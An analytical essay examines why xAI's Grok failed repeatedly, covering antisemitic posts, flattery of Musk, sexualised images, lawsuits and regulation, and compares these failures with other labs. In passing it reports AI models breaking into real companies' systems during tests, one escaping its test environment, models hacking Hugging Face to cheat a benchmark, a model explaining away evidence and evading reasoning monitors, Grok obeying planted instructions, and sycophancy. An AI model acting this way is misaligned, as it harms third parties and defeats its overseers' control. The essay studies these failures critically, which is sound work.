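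The argument also assumes, without saying so, that xAI had tried. Musk's few hours of prompt editing hardly count, and there is no sign that the company had written the examples roon had in mind. Devin Kim's lawsuit alleges that he worked on reassessing Grok's political bias after the Hitler posts, according to *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026). If so, at least some of the careful work came after the failure.

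So the conclusion is too strong. But Grok's failures do show that computing power doesn't guarantee alignment, because a rich lab can read the published methods and still lack the experienced people, or the interest, needed to make its model behave well.

### The argument that only care was missing

The optimistic argument is that alignment capacity had already spread to xAI, and that the lab failed through lack of care. Grok usually behaved normally. The private app seems to have done so even on 8 July, and the bot's praise of Hitler largely ended once xAI deleted the old instructions. In Migliarini and colleagues' large sample, about one reply in a thousand was toxic. A lab that couldn't align its model at all would have trouble with routine questions too. On this view, a day of testing before each change would have prevented most of the scandals.

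But ordinary behaviour may not be much of an achievement. A model trained on web text and standard example conversations tends to become the polite, mildly left-liberal assistant that roon described. Yudkowsky joked in July that alignment by default works great, "so long as you're not too picky" about what kind you get. Alignment capacity is the ability to produce the behaviour a developer intends, and Musk wanted a character that differed from the default. Grok's ordinary behaviour in the app shows only that xAI could make a standard chatbot.

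Faults ended when the instructions changed, but this is also less reassuring than it sounds, because xAI often added instructions to cover up a fault, as it did when Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions. If such a patch works, users see the same behavior as if xAI had retrained the model, at least until somebody words the question differently.

New faults kept appearing. The bot's flattery of Musk and the sexualised images followed within six months of the Hitler posts. In August 2026, users exploited a loophole involving their X profile descriptions to make Grok post offensive messages, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). This fits the sharp rise in obedience to planted instructions that xAI had measured in Grok 4.20. Nine days later, The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributed a burst of bizarre replies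 to a technical glitch, which probably had nothing to do with alignment.

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX in November 2026, ten months after the international uproar over Grok's sexualized images (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). The states allege that Grok produced sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, despite safety measures that the company had promised (Puri, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI*). If the states can prove this, it would suggest a lack of ability only if the promised safeguards failed, not if the company never properly installed them.

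Repeated failures are to be expected whether a lab is unable to align its models or has weak processes, so a list of scandals isn't enough to tell which problem it has. But the list is evidence against the hope that one very bad week would make a company careful.

xAI has also not produced a reliably loyal Grok, if that is what Musk wants. In November 2026, Grok criticised him for being friendly with an X user whom *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes as a Nazi. Musk may not mind, since a chatbot that sometimes criticises its owner looks more independent. But the incident is hard to reconcile with the idea that xAI has precise control over Grok's character and merely forgets to check it.

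### An illustrative calculation for 8 July

The weight of these arguments depends on how surprising each piece of evidence would be under each explanation. A small calculation illustrates this. Its inputs are guesses, so the percentages matter less than how they change when an input changes.

If inability, choice and weak process start out equally likely to be the main cause of the Hitler posts, the updated probability of each depends on two estimates. The first is how likely the posts would have been if that explanation were true, and the second is how likely Grok would then have been to behave normally without the disputed instructions. The updated probability is the product of these two estimates divided by 0.27, the sum of the products for all three explanations.

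| Main cause | Likelihood of the posts | Likelihood of normal behaviour without the instructions | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 22% |
| Choice | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 11% |
| Weak process | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 67% |

Choice gets a low number in the first column because Musk gained nothing from "MechaHitler". Inability and weak process get equal numbers there, since a lab that can't control its model and a lab that doesn't check its updates could both end up with such posts. They differ only in the second column, which is based on the assumption that a model its developer couldn't control would probably have misbehaved in the app too.

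That assumption may be wrong, because Grok's fault could have been too narrow for ordinary questions to trigger, as with Dubiński and colleagues' poisoned-recipe model. Raising the 0.20 to 0.60 makes normal behaviour equally likely under all three explanations, so that behaviour no longer counts as evidence for any of them. Inability and weak process then have a probability of 46% each, and choice has 8%.

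Multiplying the two columns also assumes that they are independent pieces of evidence, and naming one "main" cause is a simplification when several contributed. A larger problem is that the result doesn't measure how far alignment capacity has spread. The 67% is the probability that weak process was the main cause of the posts, not that xAI could align Grok. xAI could have lacked that ability even if weak process caused the posts. Musk's admission on 12 July that he couldn't get the politics right is evidence about xAI's ability, even if a bad update caused everything that happened on 8 July.

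### Google's images and OpenAI's flattery

If companies with large safety teams have had similar failures, Grok's are weaker evidence that xAI lacked something its rivals had. Google had one in February 2024, when its Gemini app produced pictures of Asian Nazi soldiers, black Founding Fathers and a female pope. DiResta noted that users got such results even when they asked for a male pope.

Raghavan (2024), the Google senior vice president in charge, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce only one ethnicity, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised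 staff better launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), according to Michigan Public (2024). Those measures mostly address a weak process, although Raghavan describes difficulty controlling the model.

OpenAI's failure in April 2025 is stronger evidence against the view that care is enough, because OpenAI had been fairly careful. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt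 slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it had reacted positively.

OpenAI acknowledged that part of this was a bad decision, but it also didn't know how its changes would interact and had no test for the fault that resulted. A lab can't be careful about a problem it doesn't know to look for, so care and skill are harder to separate than proponents of the optimistic argument suppose.

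The July incident at xAI was the same kind of failure as the other two, as Goedecke argued. In each case, the developer pushed its model in a direction it wanted and went too far. The February and May edits to Grok, which xAI blamed on people acting without permission, were a different kind of failure.

xAI also failed more often. Grok had six widely reported episodes in 2025, while the Gemini images and the flattering update are the comparable ones usually held against its two larger rivals. The count isn't entirely fair, because the bot posts in public and its critics are watching. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, saw an advantage in this. He called Grok in some ways "the most collectively-supervised AI on the planet", since anyone could search for what it had posted. A chatbot that writes something equally vile in a private conversation embarrasses its maker only if the user shares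 it.

The companies also responded differently. Google turned off image generation of people and promised extensive testing before restoring it. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday, a kind of fix xAI often used, but only to limit the damage until it could remove the faulty model. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. xAI disabled the bot's text replies and restored them within days, launching Grok 4 in the meantime. xAI's explanation was more specific than Google's in one respect, because it quoted the instructions it blamed. But xAI never explained why nobody had tested the update, whereas OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its own testers.

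DiResta found the contrast sharpest in May 2025, when Grok began talking about white genocide. Musk posted about South African politics and a video game character, and had not acknowledged Grok's behavior when DiResta wrote. In 2024, he had said that Gemini's images exposed Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming", and by his account a senior Google executive then spent an hour on the phone assuring him of a fix.

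### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several of xAI's larger rivals disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, failures with more serious consequences than offensive posts. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors that left models with internet access. At OpenAI, a model found its own way out of the test environment. OpenAI's models then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Fortune (2026).

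These incidents raise the same question as the July update. If a testing firm sets up an exercise badly and the model attacks a real company, the firm's process was clearly weak, but should the model have noticed and stopped? In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude had regularly written that it was in a simulation, as the testers had told it. In September, after a closer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had also been misaligned, because they had explained away evidence that the targets were real and pursued their task recklessly.

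The company reached this conclusion partly by rerunning a model from points midway through an incident and editing the evidence it saw. When the company made the signs that the system was real clearer, Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had connected the same model to the internet deliberately, rather than through a configuration error, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

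xAI's account of July 2025 resembles Anthropic's first version. It identified a faulty update and varied the instructions to see which ones mattered, but it published no test of how much the model itself had contributed. Anthropic's experience suggests that such an explanation can be correct and still leave out the more important half.

The disclosures also show how long a fault can stay hidden when outsiders can't see it. Anthropic's fourth incident dated from January 2026 but came to light only in August, when staff were assembling records for an outside investigator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for others. Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, and Google had not disclosed this until The Wall Street Journal reported it in September. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports Google's explanation that "the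 model acted appropriately", because Gemini had apparently realised it was in the wrong systems and took nothing. Grok's posts about Hitler, by contrast, were public within seconds. Ranking labs by their known failures will therefore make xAI look worse than it should compared with companies whose models do most of their work in private.

So the leading labs haven't solved alignment either, and there is no complete solution for other labs to adopt. When Anthropic simulated part of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement but still far from a solution. xAI differs from these labs mainly in how often it failed in public and how little it tested beforehand, and less in the kind of failure it had.

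### Hard problem or careless company?

People who read the Grok incidents as proof that alignment is hard see xAI's failures as a more spectacular version of a problem every developer has. They usually point to how developers make these models. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book with Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI, told 80,000 Hours that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. If ordinary software threatens a reporter, an engineer can find the line of code responsible, but a language model has no such line. Journalist Kevin Roose, who had a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, doubts that even the most sophisticated companies have worked out how to balance a model's personality.

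Others see mainly carelessness. Mowshowitz thought the failure was highly avoidable for a developer that knew what it was doing, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for neglecting precautions that their own companies take. Igor Babuschkin, who led xAI's engineering, described the tone Musk set as "a maniacal sense of urgency". 80,000 Hours connects this to a procedure Musk applies across his companies, which begins with questioning every requirement and deleting any part of a process that he can. That procedure could easily eliminate a test of hostile threads.

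Yudkowsky belongs partly to both camps. He wrote that if somebody had predicted in 2005 that an AI company would accidentally make its system call itself MechaHitler, he would have thought they were exaggerating their pessimism for effect. He also mocked the industry for training on unfiltered text to save a small expense. Tice and colleagues' experiments with filtered training text give that criticism some support.

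The two readings differ on whether a careful lab would have produced the combative, right-leaning and decent chatbot that Musk seems to have wanted. Nobody has published a serious attempt to build one. Grok's later gains in honesty and refusals suggest that more effort would have helped a good deal. The GPT-4o update suggests that a careful lab might still have released something embarrassing, though probably milder. Most of the evidence therefore points to carelessness as the larger cause of what went wrong in July, combined with a task that was harder than xAI realised.

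Carelessness is not a very reassuring explanation, though. Mowshowitz pointed out that people who blame a failure on a lack of skill can draw opposite conclusions. Some assume that the company will acquire the skill, while others assume that it won't and that the failures will continue. He thought the second group was mostly right in cases like this. If the obstacle is a company's priorities, publishing better methods will not remove it.

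### What Grok can show about more capable systems

Researchers who worry about alignment mostly have in mind future systems, much more capable than a chatbot, that would act on their own for long periods and do work that people can't easily check. By contrast, anyone could see that Grok's posts were bad, and xAI could delete them and switch the bot off. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has argued that if labs only had to train away faults that are easy to detect, alignment would be one of the easier engineering problems.

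Faults that a developer can't see are harder to deal with. The break-ins of 2026 are a mild example. Anthropic's tests found that automated monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitors to treat the targets as simulated. xAI didn't face that difficulty in July 2025, when screenshots were enough to reveal the fault.

Grok's failures can't show that much more capable systems are impossible to align, because a lab's failure to align current systems through haste is little evidence of how hard the more difficult task is. Even a perfectly polite Grok would have been weak evidence that xAI could control a system able to recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

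Some optimists expect each generation of models to help align the next, slightly more capable one. This requires the first model to be well behaved, so faults in current models matter more than they appear to. SpaceXAI has already used Grok to prepare training examples for Grok's successor. Much of alignment research is conceptual work that is very hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, argues that current models barely seem to try on such work, and that character training has not solved problems like this in practice.

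Grok is better evidence about how a company behaves under pressure, and that behavior could carry over to stronger systems because the same people would be in charge. Two days after the Hitler posts, Musk promised to fix another political answer by the next morning. The following week the US military announced contracts with four AI companies, including xAI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told 80,000 Hours that the industry is still playing "on easy mode", where faults are glaring and nobody has to search for subtle sabotage in systems people depend on. A company that skips the checks while faults are obvious could later cause a disaster by neglecting the work, even if alignment turns out to be fairly tractable.

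## What each explanation recommends and what outside pressure changed

If xAI lacked the skill to shape Grok's behaviour, other labs could help by sharing what they know. This has already worked for refusals, which improved after xAI adopted a training technique from OpenAI. Giving Grok the political character Musk wanted would take more: a shared set of hostile threads to test on, worked examples of good answers to touchy questions, and people experienced in writing them.

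Sharing alignment methods does little if a lack of methods didn't cause the incidents. With better methods, xAI's engineers could have made the correction Musk promised with "Will fix in the morning" without changing dozens of other answers, but only people who liked the correction would consider that an improvement. Better methods also wouldn't have stopped somebody from editing the live prompt at 3:15 AM in May.

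If xAI chose the behaviour, the remedies are disclosure, customer pressure and law. A company can publish the values it intends before it trains a model, so that critics can compare them with how the model behaves. Customers can leave, and legislators can ban some outputs. But a statement of values would not have prevented the Hitler posts, even though xAI would presumably have ruled out praise for Hitler and meant it. Fines don't make a lab better at controlling its model either, so a lab that can't control a feature can only obey the law by withdrawing it.

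If weak process caused the incidents, the remedy is change control, which means applying the usual software checks to every change to a prompt, a model or the software around it. Incident reports and outside audits check that the company follows its own rules. None of this stops an owner who wants a slanted chatbot, because he can approve the slant himself. And if the engineers can't remove a fault, testing only reveals it. Before releasing Grok 4.1, xAI measured how often it lied, and shipped the reasoning version with a rate of 49%.

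Still, change control is the most sensible place to start when nobody is sure of the cause, because it creates the kind of records that could show who made the May edit.

### Pressure after the Hitler posts

Turkey acted within a day. Grok had also posted vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder, and on 9 July 2025 an Ankara court ordered a block on about 50 of its posts. The order can't be the reason Grok stopped, because xAI switched off the bot's text replies at 3:13 PM Pacific time on 8 July, which was 1:13 AM on 9 July in Ankara, before any court had opened. xAI's explanation of 12 July did not mention Turkey. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, so the powers used to block Grok's abuse can also be used to block legitimate criticism. More generally, a government that uses law to correct a chatbot's values may substitute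 its own.

Three members of the US House of Representatives, Democrats Josh Gottheimer and Tom Suozzi and Republican Don Bacon, wrote to Musk about the antisemitic posts. Their letter probably changed little, because xAI had already deleted the instructions it blamed and had explained itself in May under much less pressure. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, with questions about the military's contract with xAI. Her letter had no visible effect, and in January 2026, during the next scandal, Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks.

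On 14 July 2025, six days after the Hitler posts, the Pentagon announced xAI's contract, worth up to $200 million, along with similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials had presumably negotiated xAI's contract before the posts, but they could have delayed it. There is no public sign that they demanded any change to Grok first.

A second federal customer, the General Services Administration, did hesitate. In August, Wired reported that the agency, which buys software for civilian agencies, had dropped Grok from a planned offering after the posts. Wired later reported that the White House had told it to put Grok back. In September the agency announced a deal at 42 cents per government department for 18 months. In the meantime, xAI had published its first model card and a revised risk framework, possibly to reassure government buyers. But if the White House ordered the reversal,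 xAI didn't need to make those changes to win back the agency's business.

Pressure from the European Union was more likely to change something. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is a convenient way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. At the end of July xAI said it would sign only the safety chapter, and complained that other parts were harmful to innovation.

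Signatories to that chapter must write a risk framework and report on their models. xAI published its revised framework and the Grok 4 model card on 20 August, about three weeks later. The match in content and timing suggests that the code contributed to their publication. xAI also had other reasons, since it had missed its own deadline for the framework and researchers at rival labs were publicly criticising it for the missing card. The transparency chapter, one of the two that xAI refused, is relevant to the choice explanation because it covers documentation of how a developer designed and trained a model. Regulators would need that documentation to find out what values xAI had tried to instil.

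### The sexualised images

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools for generating and editing images. On X, anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag the @grok bot and ask it to change the person's clothes, and the bot would post the result publicly. By early January users were doing this on an enormous scale, mostly with photographs of women and sometimes of children.

The most cited estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the center took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had generated. The center extrapolated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to depict children.

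The estimate that 23,000 of 4.6 million images appeared to show children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone allows a true figure from roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Judging ages and deciding what counts as sexualised probably add more uncertainty than that. The 3 million figure also can't be treated as a count of victims, since some of the images may show invented people or adults who agreed. The center is also a critic of X, which sued it in 2023 and lost in the trial court.

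A separate analysis gives some support for the order of magnitude of the center's estimate. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cites a count of about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day, compared with the center's estimate of about 11,400 an hour over eleven days. Even if both figures were several times too high, the number of images would still be very large.

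xAI tightened the tools in steps. It first limited them on X to paying users. Then, on 14 January, X's safety account said that the company had stopped the @grok bot from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had announced temporary bans, the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation, and eight US senators had written to X and other AI companies, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026). California's attorney general announced an investigation the same day, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported.

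Outside pressure very plausibly caused these restrictions, though so much of it arrived in one week that they can't be credited to any single regulator. In May and July 2025 xAI removed the offending behaviour within a day. This time it took more than two weeks to stop the bot from undressing real people, and its first step was to limit the feature to paying customers. A company that released something by mistake would normally restore the earlier version at once. Reversing only under outside pressure is what one would expect if the company had wanted the feature and accepted its risks.

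California followed with a cease-and-desist letter to xAI on 16 January (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026)). A week later, 35 state attorneys general wrote that other AI products had similar problems but that Grok "merits special attention" (Singer, Chun and colleagues' *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* (2026)). They wanted users to be able to stop Grok from editing their pictures, and they wanted safeguards that did more than put the images behind a paywall (Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*). The Pennsylvania Attorney General was encouraged that xAI had been willing to meet the attorneys general.

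### What the states allege

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, and New Mexico did so on 1 December. All three states accuse the companies of releasing Grok without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. No court has ruled on the claims.

Oregon's complaint has the most technical detail. The state alleges that Grok lacked several protections that Oregon calls standard in the industry: adequate red-teaming before release, filters on requests and finished images, independent evaluation, and monitoring of users' new ways around the limits. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield says the company considered the missing safeguards "a feature, not a bug" and promoted them as "spicy mode".

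Virginia makes the same argument from xAI's own prompts. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the state quotes published instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean a person is underage. xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May 2025, so the state's lawyers could read them. Disclosure can therefore give a regulator evidence of what a company intended, but it also gives the company a reason to disclose less.

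*New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (Vikram, 2026) reports that the state's suit names Musk personally as well as his companies. The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of adults and children living there, and that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants. *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the state's press release gives no dates for the warnings. A warning before the December launch would suggest that xAI knowingly accepted the risk, while a warning in January would show only that it was slow to act.

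If these safeguards were missing, it was probably because xAI didn't want them enough, rather than because it lacked the skill to add them. Producing a combative but decent political character may be hard, and a company could fail at it for lack of skill. Blocking requests to undress someone in a photograph is a much more familiar problem. Virginia argues that most major developers had designed their products to prevent this, and xAI itself restricted the @grok bot within days once it decided to. xAI could have built or bought such a safeguard, and it advertised the permissive result.

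xAI probably chose the permissive feature but not the worst images it produced. It is hard to believe that Musk or his engineers would have approved the pictures of children if a tester had shown them the images beforehand. In the terms used for the other incidents, they chose looser limits and tolerated a foreseeable risk. That was still a choice, and better engineering methods would not have changed it.

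The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, rejects this account. In the statement Silverman quotes, it calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and blames people who broke its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It says it acted promptly when they found ways to misuse the tool, and that classifiers now screen every image request before generation and every image afterwards. Musk said in January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, a claim that does not cover other sexualised images. Maruf reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that the company also sued a user in July 2026, accusing them of making child abuse material with Grok.

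The case for inability would be much more convincing if strong classifiers were already running in December 2025 and users defeated them. The company's statement does not include the date they were deployed. Launch records and pre-release test results would settle the question, and they may come out in the lawsuits.

Both sides could also use the figures on abuse reports. Reports from xAI and X to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. Oregon treats the increase as evidence of weak safeguards, but it could also mean that the companies were detecting more of the abuse. The state adds that fewer than one in ten of the more than 135,000 reports xAI had submitted since the start of 2025 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on.

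The states say the restrictions didn't end the problem. Virginia alleges that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website after 14 January. Penalties might give the company a stronger reason to stop this. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and New Mexico $5,000. The company spends billions on AI infrastructure, so the total would matter only if courts counted each image, or each affected user, as a separate violation.

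### Would current law have required more?

Several laws now require AI companies to test or disclose, but most took effect too late for the 2025 incidents or concern other dangers.

| Law | When it began to apply | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | August 2023 for X | An assessment before X added features likely to have a critical impact on risks such as illegal content |
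| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and reports of serious incidents, for the most powerful models |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A published risk framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| US Take It Down Act | May 2026 for platforms | Removal of intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request |

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Had SB 53 been in force, xAI would have had to publish a report on the model at release, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Praise for Hitler falls well short of that, so xAI could have complied fully without testing how Grok responds to hostile threads. The prompt edits of February and May would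 not have triggered a report, because editing a prompt doesn't create a new model.

Under SB 53, a large developer must also follow its own published framework or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. In August 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate well above the limit it had set a week earlier, and it faced no consequences. The same breach in 2026 could have led to a fine. xAI dropped the numerical limit in June 2026. It may have had good scientific reasons, but a law that punishes companies for missing their own targets also encourages them to set vague ones.

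Grok 4 largely escaped the AI Act because xAI released it on 9 July 2025, a few weeks before the cutoff. Developers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duties apply immediately to newer models, but the European Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026. The code of practice also focuses on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A chatbot that insults people in public does not clearly fall under any of these.

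xAI has meanwhile gone to court against state laws. At the end of 2025 it sued California over a requirement to publish a summary of training data, which might have helped outsiders judge whether xAI had trained Grok on Musk's "divisive facts". In April 2026 it sued to block Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, calling it an attempt "to embed the State's preferred views" in them, according to Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026). The Colorado objection has some force, for the same reason that Turkey's order is worrying. It is much weaker against a law that only requires a company to disclose what it did, since disclosure leaves the choice of values to the developer.

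The Digital Services Act came closest to requiring the right test at the right time. It applied to X throughout 2025, and it covers platform features, such as a bot that posts in public, regardless of which model they use. If the image tools were likely to have a critical impact on the spread of illegal content, X had to assess that risk before launching them in Europe. On 26 January 2026, about four weeks after the flood of images began, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had done so.
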